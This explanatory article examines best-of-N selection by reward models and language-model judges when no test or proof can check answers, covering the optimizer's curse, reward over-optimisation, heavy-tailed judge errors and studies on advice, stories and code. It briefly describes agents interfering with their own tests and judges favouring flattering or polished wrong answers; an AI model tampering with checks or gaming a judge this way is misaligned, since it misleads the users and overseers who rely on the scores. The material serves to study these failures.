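# Choosing the best of many AI answers when no test or proof can check them

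## What is best-of-N selection, and what is lost when no test or proof can check the answers?

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model without changing the model. The system generates N answers to the same request, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. A machine can score code by running it and mathematics by checking a proof, but most requests to language models can't be checked either way. The score then comes from a person's or a model's judgment, and choosing the highest score among many answers may favor those whose scores are mistakenly high. One could respond by generating fewer answers or by judging them better, and it is not obvious which matters more.

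Suppose a woman asks a model whether to take a job in another city when her father, who lives near her, is in failing health. The model that writes the answers is called the generator, and it stays fixed. It writes 16 drafts, so N is 16. Each complete draft is a candidate (for an agent that acts over many steps, a candidate is one complete run). A second model reads the request and gives each draft a numerical score, and the woman receives the draft with the highest score.

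Anything that scores candidates is a verifier: a test suite, a proof checker, a model, a person. A verifier whose scores are matters of opinion is a judge. The judge in the example could be a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to give answers a numerical score, or an ordinary language model prompted to grade, perhaps against a list of weighted criteria (a rubric). Executable and formal checks run code or check a proof, so their results don't depend on opinion. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat best-of-N with a learned scorer as the standard rule when programmatic checks are missing or incomplete. Where such checks exist, the usual pattern is to generate candidates, test them, discard the failures and rank the rest.

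True quality is how well a draft serves the woman's purpose, regardless of its score. The system never observes it, but researchers estimate it, often with a reference judge, a stronger or independent judge that measures the results and never does the selecting. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealisation and wants researchers to state what the independent evaluation in each study measures.

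A high win rate on the score used to select an answer is no evidence of the answer's quality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the selected answer beats a single new draft, according to the scorer, at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 94% for 16 drafts. Any scorer that rarely gives ties will come close to that limit, even one that ranks drafts by a meaningless checksum of their letters.

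### What code and mathematics rely on

Programmers and mathematicians have six main defences against a bad candidate with a good score. Each rests on something specific.

- Running tests rests on a statement of what the program should do, written as inputs and expected results that a machine can execute.
- Hidden tests rest on a further set of such statements that played no part in the search.
- Proof checking rests on a formal statement of the problem and a trusted program that accepts only valid steps.
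- A majority vote rests on final answers short and standard enough to count as the same or different.
- Checking each step rests on examples of steps that somebody has labelled right or wrong.
- Sealing the test environment rests on control over what the candidate can touch while the check runs.

Hidden tests are useful because a test that helped to choose an answer is no longer independent evidence for it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which an automated tool wrote the visible tests. Of the patches that passed the visible tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33.0%) failed the hidden tests. After the models revised their patches against the visible tests, more patches passed them, but the share of those that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude 3.7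 Sonnet and 35.9% for GPT-4o. The experiment used old models and a single set-up, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems.

Proof checking is the strictest of the six. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a tool called Comparator for proofs in the formal language Lean. It builds the submission in a sandbox, confirms that the submitted theorem matches the trusted statement of the problem, restricts which axioms the proof may use, and passes the proof to Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each inference. The kernel cannot detect a formal statement that misrepresents the problem, so the workflow leaves that check to a reviewer. The risk is greater if the generator also writes the statement. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that verification then shows only that the program meets the model's own specification.

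Voting needs no verifier. The system extracts a final answer from each candidate and returns the most frequent one. This is difficult even in mathematics, because software has to recognise that one half and 0.5 are the same answer, and *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) calls the parsers that do this brittle. Step checking usually means using a process reward model, which scores each line of reasoning based on the lines before it. Such a model is also a judge, but it has unusually good training data because, as Hariri and colleagues note, it learns from labels on individual steps.

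The need for sealing is older than language models. Wu and colleagues review an early program-repair set-up for the PHP interpreter that used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests. Agents that can edit files have many more ways to interfere with their tests. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) names three conditions for trusting an executable check: it must run correctly, its pass conditions must represent the task, and the model must be unable to interfere with it. Sealing addresses only the third condition, by cutting off access to test files, leftover answers and internal network channels.

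### Which foundations are missing elsewhere

No test can show whether the advice to the woman with the job offer is good, because its consequences will take years to appear, and she will see them only for the choice she makes. A program could check the arithmetic on salary and rent, or confirm that the draft mentions her father, but a draft could pass both checks and still be bad advice. Hidden tests aren't an option either, because there are no tests of the advice to hold back. The closest substitute is a second judge, which gives another opinion but may share the first judge's weaknesses.

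A proof checker can't assess advice because no formal statement of good advice exists. Voting does a little better. One could sort the 16 drafts into "go", "stay" and "ask for a later start date" and find the most common recommendation, but much of the value of advice is in its reasons and tact, and no two drafts word those the same way. Step checking suits algebra, where a line either follows from the previous one or doesn't. But sensible advisers will disagree about whether "your father would want you to go" is a sound step, so the labels on such steps would be opinions.

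Better tools alone would not resolve this last difficulty. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a class of unverifiable tasks, in which the set of correct outputs depends on who is evaluating. For these tasks, an answer's true quality is its quality for a particular evaluator, and a judge trained on the average preferences of other people may choose answers that don't suit that evaluator.

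Writing is in a similar position to advice. Programs can measure length, spelling or the presence of a required fact, but they miss most of what readers respond to. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict real human choices in seven fields, from merged code and accepted proofs to short stories and jokes. They compared programs with written criteria that a language model used to score the work. In every field, the written criteria captured some preference that the programs missed. This was true even in mathematics and software, because people want more from a patch than passing its tests.

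Research and agentic work can be checked only in part. A researcher can rerun the code behind a finding or have a machine check a lemma, but neither shows whether the question was worth asking or the interpretation is right. A program can often check the result of an agent's work, such as whether a file exists or a meeting is in the calendar. But *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks built around such checks, left out 17 generated tasks because its hard-coded checkers could not verify at least one success criterion, typically one involving layout or visual alignment. Healthcare and business tool use are even harder to check, according to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling*.

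Sealing the judge off from the agent is the only defence that works everywhere, because it depends on controlling access, not on knowing the right answer. An operator can stop an agent from editing the judge's prompt or reading its notes. But sealing protects less here than it does in code, because the judge has to read the candidate answer, and a sandbox can't stop the answer's wording from swaying the verdict.

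*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, finds that current systems do well on tasks with a mechanical check, however difficult the task. Without one, it finds, failures are easy to miss because the output looks acceptable and takes a lot of work to audit. Bad advice in good prose, for example, is harder to notice than a crash.

### Tests make mistakes too

Even for code, verifiers can be imperfect. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

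OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% had material flaws in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't ask for, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

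The 138 audited problems were ones that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. Bad tests are probably more common among such problems, so Wu and colleagues rightly object to reading the figure as a rate for the whole benchmark. But if the reviewers were right, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed even if the other 362 are all sound.

Those errors mostly reject good work. Tests also accept bad work, which is more dangerous for selection because each additional draw is another chance to hit a wrong answer that passes. In one SWE-bench Verified problem that *Probe to Generate* (2026) examines, the tests check the output of a text-escaping function but not the link-processing code that depends on it, so an incomplete fix passes. Wu and colleagues report that the strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed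 the original tests, though some of those rejections may be mistaken. *SWE-ABS* describes passing the original tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct patch, but OpenAI's evidence indicates that correct patches sometimes fail them.

Tests for code can be wrong, but engineers can find and fix the errors. An engineer can open the failing test, find the line that imports `get_annotation`, and delete or repair it, and everyone who runs the suite then gets the corrected result. When a judge gives a piece of advice a score of 8.7, the score has no comparable line to correct.

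### Selecting is not training

Developers can also use the same judge's scores to train the generator, adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Selection and training both favour whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake, but they differ in how far they can change the generator's behaviour.

Best-of-N can return only a draft that the generator wrote, and the probability of returning any particular draft is at most N times the generator's probability of writing it. If the generator writes a particular oddly flattering draft once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 will return that draft at most 16 times in 1,000, however highly the judge scores it.

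The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the answers that selection returns, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made them. For best-of-N it takes a few lines to work out. Rank everything the generator might write for this request by score, and give each draft a position u between 0 and 1, so that a draft at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of the rest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N lands below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). That density is also the factor by which selection has raised the draft's probability. Its logarithm is log N + (N−1)·log u, and since log u averages −1/N over the selected drafts, the divergence comes to

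log N − (N−1)/N.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The formula gives about 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 3.2 at N = 64, so quadrupling the number of drafts adds only about 1.3 nats.

The calculation assumes that no draft appears twice. Earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely answers, where the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.7 nats), however large N is. For long prose, where drafts hardly ever repeat, the bound should be close to exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way.

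Training has no such limit built in. Developers often add a penalty on divergence, but they choose its strength, and with a weak penalty and enough steps, the one-in-a-thousand flattering draft can become the normal reply. Wahi cautions against saying that training gives the model outputs it could not produce before. A language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so the draft was already possible. Training makes it common for every later user, whereas selection leaves the generator unchanged. This distinction is less clear when developers train on the winners of best-of-N, as Llama 2's did, because the judge's mistakes then affect the model's weights.

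Selection can still do harm when the divergence is bounded. Wahi gives an inequality showing that selection can increase the judge's average overestimate of quality by at most the full range of the judge's possible errors times the square root of half the divergence. The square root is 0.96 at N = 16. At N = 64 it exceeds 1, so the inequality does not rule out any possible increase.

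## Why can the highest-scoring answer be a worse answer?

The highest-scoring draft is usually not as good as its score, even if it is the best of the 16. The woman with the job offer has no reason to mind, because she wants good advice and never sees the score. But drawing more drafts can also make the winning advice worse, which does hurt her. Both effects widen the gap between score and true quality, so a wide gap alone doesn't show whether the advice got worse.

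### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied inflated estimates in management decisions. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three projects that are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each error averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the project with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

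The winning estimate is also too high when the projects differ and the analyst usually picks the best one. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. Selection still clearly helps, because a random pick would be worth 0 on average, while picking the highest estimate would average 0.46 even if every wrong pick were the worst project. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper put the overestimate at 0.22 because of an error in its simulation.

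Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value the analyst expected beforehand. This removes the disappointment but may not change the choice. If the analyst expected the same value for every project and the estimates are equally noisy, each estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards that value, so the same project still comes first.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real. Suppose a draft's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Then each extra point of score brings, on average,

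Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of quality. If the variances are equal, half of every extra point is real. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of 16 drafts is then 1.2 better than an average draft, and its score overstates it by another 1.2. For the best of 64, both figures are 1.7. The woman gets better advice from 64 drafts than from 16, although the winning score exaggerates more.

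### When quality itself falls

The formula can't explain why quality eventually fell in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge and called its scores gold. They had this gold model label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. Each smaller model then selected the best of n answers to everyday instructions. As n grew, the smaller model's own scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

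The gold scores followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α sets the early gain and β the later damage. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger selecting models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores.

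One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the selecting model scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado full of debris, which the selecting model scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. But best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions don't follow the average trend. Ranking potholes above the sponge also shows that the gold model makes mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that selection can lower quality as measured by the gold model, but it can't show at what N a human reader would notice.

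Training the judge on more data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment of the same kind with 8,192 answers per prompt and judges trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score selection could reach grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

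Gao and colleagues think answer quality falls mainly because selection finds answers unlike those in the judge's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The judge may learn to prefer longer answers without limit, and a search through enough drafts will find one that is far too long.

### How N moves the winner up the ranking

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of N to a single curve. Let u again be a draft's position in the score ranking, from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of drafts at that position. If the judge is good, Q rises all the way to u = 1.

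The winner's position has density N·u^(N−1), as in the earlier calculation of the divergence. Averaging quality over that density gives the expected true quality of the selected draft:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Gui and colleagues describe the identity as standard and cite earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025). The judge affects it only through Q, so only the order of the scores matters. Raising N leaves Q unchanged but shifts weight towards the top of the ranking. A single draft has a 1% chance of scoring above the 99th percentile, while the highest-scoring of 64 drafts has a 47% chance.

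To see what this can do, imagine a judge that ranks drafts perfectly except at the very top. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile. The top 1% of scores go to worthless drafts, perhaps ones that praise the woman's courage and give no advice at all, so Q(u) = 0 there. The integral then stops at 0.99:

V(N) = N/(N+1) × 0.99^(N+1).

| N | Quality with a flawless judge | Quality with the 1% defect | Chance that the winner is worthless |
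|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 47% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 92% |

Average quality peaks at nine drafts, and a tenth leaves it unchanged. An extra draft matters only if it scores higher than every earlier one. After nine drafts, the top-scoring one is usually good, so replacing it with another good draft improves quality only a little, while replacing it with a worthless one loses nearly all of it. With 69 or more drafts to choose from, the woman would do better with a single unselected draft.

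Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises everywhere, more drafts never hurt. If Q rises and then falls, as it does here, then once an extra draft stops helping, no later one will help either.

### Why a small test misses the defect

If scoring is flawed only in the top fraction d of scores, the flaw can change the result only when the winning answer comes from that fraction. With N answers, the chance of this is 1 − (1−d)^N, which is at most N·d. The chance is negligible when N is far below 1/d and about 63% when N equals 1/d.

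The judge above could do well in a developer's tests and still fail when choosing among many drafts. With four drafts, its picks would have an average quality of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for a flawless judge and 0.49 for a single draft. Developers usually test a judge by counting how often it picks the better of two answers. This judge would be right about 98% of the time, because only about 2% of random pairs include exactly one of the worthless drafts. But with 256 drafts, it would pick a worthless one for the woman nine times out of ten.

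Testing a judge with more drafts doesn't rule out failure at still larger numbers. Gui and colleagues prove that, however well quality holds up as the number of drafts, N, grows to some limit K, a judge with almost the same results up to K could still fail beyond it. Their audit uses labelled answers to cap N, and they warn against extrapolating past the number of answers tested.

### Which errors let bad answers win

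The 1% defect was an assumption. Whether a real judge has a similar defect depends on how often it makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues start with a simple model in which quality has an upper and a lower limit, and the score is quality plus an error independent of quality.

Suppose half the drafts are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). To get the same score as a good draft, a bad one needs a scoring error one point larger. The chance that a draft with a given score is good therefore depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The table shows this chance for three common error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

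| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal (Gaussian) errors, each further point is harder to reach than the one before. To score 3, a bad draft needs an error 12 times rarer than the one a good draft needs. To score 10, it needs one about 13,000 times rarer. Higher scores are therefore more trustworthy, and quality keeps improving with N, although eventually very slowly.

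Laplace errors have an exponential tail, so an error one point larger is 2.7 times rarer, however large the error already is. The odds that a high-scoring draft is good therefore never exceed 2.7 to 1. Quality levels off, and further drafts waste money but do no harm.

Student-t errors are heavy-tailed: huge errors are rare, but not much rarer than merely large ones. A draft that scores 100 almost certainly does so because of a huge error, which could have happened to a good draft or a bad one. The score is then almost useless as a guide to quality, and the quality of the chosen draft falls back to average. With the errors in the table, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11.

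A judge that agrees better with true quality postpones this decline but doesn't prevent it. When Gui and colleagues raised the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 in one set of simulations with even heavier tails, the best N rose from 12 to 32. Quality still fell after that, by 0.30 standard deviations at N = 512, compared with 0.50 at the lower correlation. They also prove that if even a small share of otherwise normal errors is heavy-tailed, quality eventually returns to the average. A smaller share delays this decline.

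Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved a similar result about heavy tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They mainly study training, where they show that a penalty on divergence can fail to prevent the problem, but they also consider accepting any answer whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, and quality has a lighter tail than the errors, the quality of accepted answers returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential, quality rises without limit, because Kwa and colleagues don't assume that it has a maximum. Their theorems on selection don't cover Laplace errors, but Gui and colleagues do.

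Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. When one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat, the scores were close to a normal distribution. But 16,000 texts are too few to tell us much about errors that affect one text in a million. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality shouldn't fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, though they say OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

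Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a slight dependence between the judge's errors and the quality of the answers is enough to cause failure. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores answers exactly right, except for middling ones, within one standard deviation of the average, where it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and none is heavy-tailed. Still, a very high score is far more likely to belong to an overrated middling answer than to a truly exceptional one, so the quality of the chosen answer stops improving. Kwa and colleagues state that it returns to 0, the average. By my reckoning it settles at 1, the top of the middling range, because a better middling answer needs a smaller error to reach the same score.

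### Errors that are largest on bad answers

The worst case is when the judge's errors vary most on bad answers. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are normally distributed and their spread depends on the answer's quality, then as the number of drafts, N, becomes very large, the quality of the selected answer converges on the level with the widest spread. If that level is below average, best-of-N is worse than picking a draft at random. This happened in one of their simulations. In another, quality fell as N grew even though the judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

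Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same effect for answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread. With few drafts, the averages matter most and selection helps. With many drafts, the spread matters most, and a wrong answer almost always wins. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

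N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Small differences between judges can greatly change where the crossover comes. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about N = 7 if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and at about N = 3,000 if theirs is 1.25. Yet the two judges would perform almost the same in a test on pairs, picking the right answer 71% and 73% of the time. The formula is an approximation for large N, so the figure of 7 is rough, but the contrast between the judges doesn't depend on its exact value.

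### Do these assumptions fit judges of prose?

The quality of an answer plausibly has both an upper and a lower limit. Advice about a job offer, for example, can help only so much. If it can also do serious harm, there is still a lower limit, but it is further from the average than the upper one.

It is much harder to accept independence, which would mean that the size of the judge's error on a draft is unrelated to the draft's quality. Among the drafts that forget about the woman's father, the judge marks down the plainly careless ones but may score highly those that cover the omission with warmth and confidence. A draft that deals with the father properly leaves less room for such a mistake. If this is typical, the judge's errors vary most among bad drafts, and a large N can favour the bad drafts it overrates. But a judge might instead be erratic about unusual, excellent writing and consistent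 about dull writing, and then a large N would favour the excellent drafts. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, but neither they nor Gui and colleagues measure how a judge's errors vary with the quality of prose.

Having a judge mark out of 10 doesn't by itself protect best-of-N from heavy tails, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and squeezing them into a narrower range leaves that order unchanged. Kwa and colleagues suggest limiting the range of the reward as a remedy in training, where the size of the reward matters. A coarse scale does produce more ties. If many drafts score 10 and the system picks among them at random, quality levels off at the average for those drafts, which may be excellent or merely polished.

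Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on real data from five kinds of task with checkable answers: mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and following instructions. Each prompt had 32 answers from 2024 language models. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all involving code, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer. With one reward model, Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of taking a single program lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. The wrong programs with top scores tended to be polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation and an explanation of the code.

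The results also depended on which model wrote the programs. When Llama 3 8B wrote them, the programs that the reward model Eurus-7B scored highest were correct more often than average, by 13 percentage points. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the highest-scoring programs were correct less often than average, by about the same margin. A developer who replaces the generator but keeps the reward model therefore can't assume that a previously safe N is still safe.

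## Does drawing more answers improve writing and advice?

Failed tests showed Gui and colleagues that their judges had picked bad programs. For advice or a short story, researchers need another way to estimate true quality, and how much extra drafts seem to help depends on which estimate they use.

### Medical and science questions

The largest gains come from questions that have a written rubric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used 200 medical and 200 science questions, each with its own rubric. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, generated up to 40 answers to each question. Two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, acted as judges and scored one answer at a time from 0 to 100, using the question and the whole rubric. GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, then marked the highest-scoring answer on each criterion separately.

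The selected answer beat a single answer in all 32 settings, which combined two generators, two judges, two subjects and four values of N, the number of answers drawn (4, 8, 20 and 40). The mean gain rose from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 points at N = 40. The average quality of the answers hardly changed as N grew, so the gain came from selection.

The gain also grew about as fast as the simplest theory predicts. If answer quality and the judges' errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of 40 should gain about 2.1 times as much as the best of 4, and here it gained 2.2 times as much. So up to N = 40, the averages show no sign that selection had begun to reward the judges' mistakes.

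But the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, used the same rubric as the selecting judges, so the experiment could not reveal a fault in the rubric. It could reveal a weakness peculiar to one selecting judge, such as a bias towards flattery, provided GPT-OSS-120B didn't share it. Suppose the rubric for the woman with the job offer omits her father. A draft that ignores him then loses no marks from either judge. Drawing 40 drafts instead of 4 would raise both scores, and it might even favour drafts that leave him out, since they have more space for points that earn marks.

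If the same score both selects the answer and measures success, improvement is guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues' design lies somewhere between that case and a fully independent test. Their judges also had a list of what a good answer should contain, which few real requests include.

Zhang and colleagues tried the same judges in two other roles. In one, the judge picked up to three broad faults from a list of eight, such as unsupported facts or missing parts, and wrote feedback on them. The generator then revised its answer once. Mean scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, so a single round of feedback can sometimes raise scores as much as drawing many answers.

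Judging unfinished answers was less reliable. A judge that recognises a good finished answer can't necessarily tell which partial answer will lead to one. In beam search, the generator writes several possible next lines, the judge scores each partial answer, and the generator continues only the most promising ones. When Llama answered science questions this way, it scored between 40.5 and 54.8, depending on the judge and the size of the search, compared with 55.1 for a single ordinary answer.

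### How to ask the judge

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of asking for a verdict. They tested these by training generators on the scores and by comparing the verdicts with those of three stronger models, so the results are only indirect evidence about best-of-N.

A judge can mark each criterion true or false, or rate it from 0 to 10. Generators trained on ratings did better than those trained on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. However, GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed less well with the stronger models than its true-or-false verdicts did, though the two measures of agreement aren't strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings mainly to fewer ties. Ties should matter for best-of-N too, since a judge's scores can't show which of two tied drafts is better.

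Marking all the criteria at once takes less compute than marking them one at a time, but it made the verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings. A small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also became more lenient, especially on criteria early or midway through the list. When it marked science answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of answer pairs with tied scores rose from 32.5% to 57.0%. In the best-of-N experiment, the judges read the whole rubric at once and gave a single overall score. Marking each criterion separately might have produced larger gains, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

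Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation also helped. This order produced the best generators in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the weaker judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the explanation comes first, a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and base its verdict on it.

### Stories

Judges of fiction were also less accurate when they explained their reasoning before choosing. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the one with clearly more upvotes as the better story. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on another 2,480. The best reward models agreed with the readers on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge. A judge trained to reason before choosing agreed with them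 on only 72%.

Upvotes are a rough guide to quality, and these pairs were relatively easy because their upvote counts differed by at least 25%. Best-of-N is harder because all the drafts come from the same generator. Fein and colleagues ran a test close to best-of-N, in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and a trained reward model ranked them. When 46 crowd workers compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked, they preferred the highest 57% of the time and the lowest 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

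That is a small gain from drawing 64 stories. The test compared the judge's highest-ranked story with its lowest-ranked one, so the top story's advantage over an ordinary draft is probably even smaller. Readers' tastes differ, so the figure would be below 100% even with an excellent judge. The stories may also have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

For *StoryAlign* (2026), Xia, Peng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Several reward models then each chose one story per premise. In head-to-head comparisons, the team's own model, StoryReward, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, made the worse choice less than 30% of the time. Training on stories evidently helps a reward model choose among 16 of them. But the test compared the reward models only with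 each other, so it didn't measure how much any of them improved on a random pick.

With some judges, drawing several answers might be no better than drawing one. Xia and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three others, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, and the better version of StoryReward was right 75.0% of the time. Four of the reward models scored below 25%. The preferred story was sometimes written by a person, and most judges did worse in those cases because they tended to favour stories by language models. One weakness of the benchmark is that language models proposed most of the preferred stories, which people then checked.

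One of the four judges, at 24.0%, came from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), where it chose among several edited versions of a paragraph and its scores agreed with professional writers' judgments. A judge that can choose between edits of one paragraph may still be no use for choosing between whole stories.

### Human ratings at different values of N

Tests at a single N, the number of answers drawn, can't show whether quality has already peaked. To find out, people would need to rate the winning answers at several values of N.

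*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early experiment of this kind, which selected from up to 2,048 summaries by a model with 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. It compared reward models with ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE produced worse summaries than selecting by reward model, and their quality declined much sooner as the number of candidates grew.

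*DMoERM* (2024) reports human evaluations of answers chosen from 30, 1,000 and 6,000 candidates, with 100 prompts at each size. The evaluators compared answers chosen by one reward model with answers chosen by others. Their votes show which reward model did better at each size, but not whether the best of 6,000 was better than the best of 30.

A newer study, *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), calculates the effects of best-of-N for N from 2 to 64 using existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. This avoids collecting new ratings, but the old ones may be too coarse. If every candidate had a different score, the divergence at N = 64 would be about 3.2 nats. In the setting based on human ratings of summaries, the median divergence was 1.23 nats at N = 16 and only 1.27 at N = 64. Divergence levels off at 1.27 when about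 28% of the items share the top score, because log(1/0.28) is about 1.27. Extra candidates beyond N = 16 therefore changed almost nothing, and such data can't show what would happen with a judge who makes finer distinctions.

None of these three studies had people rate the winning answer as a current model drafted more and more answers to a request for advice. Researchers could do part of this for stories with Xia and colleagues' rankings. People ranked all 16 stories for each premise, so a judge could pick from random subsets of two, four or eight, and researchers could look up how people had ranked each pick. This would need no further annotation, although quality might start to decline only with larger sets.

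### Choosing the draft that most resembles the others

Some systems use no judge and return the draft that has most in common with the rest, which is the nearest equivalent of a majority vote. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) tested a version called semantic cluster voting. It would work as follows for the woman's 16 drafts.

1. An embedding model turns each draft into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two drafts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
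2. Each draft starts as a group of its own. The program repeatedly merges the two closest groups, measuring closeness by the average distance between their members.
3. The merges happen at greater and greater distances. The program finds the largest jump between one merge and the next, and undoes every merge above it. The groups that remain are the clusters.
4. The program takes the largest cluster and returns its most central draft, the one with the greatest total similarity to the others in the cluster.

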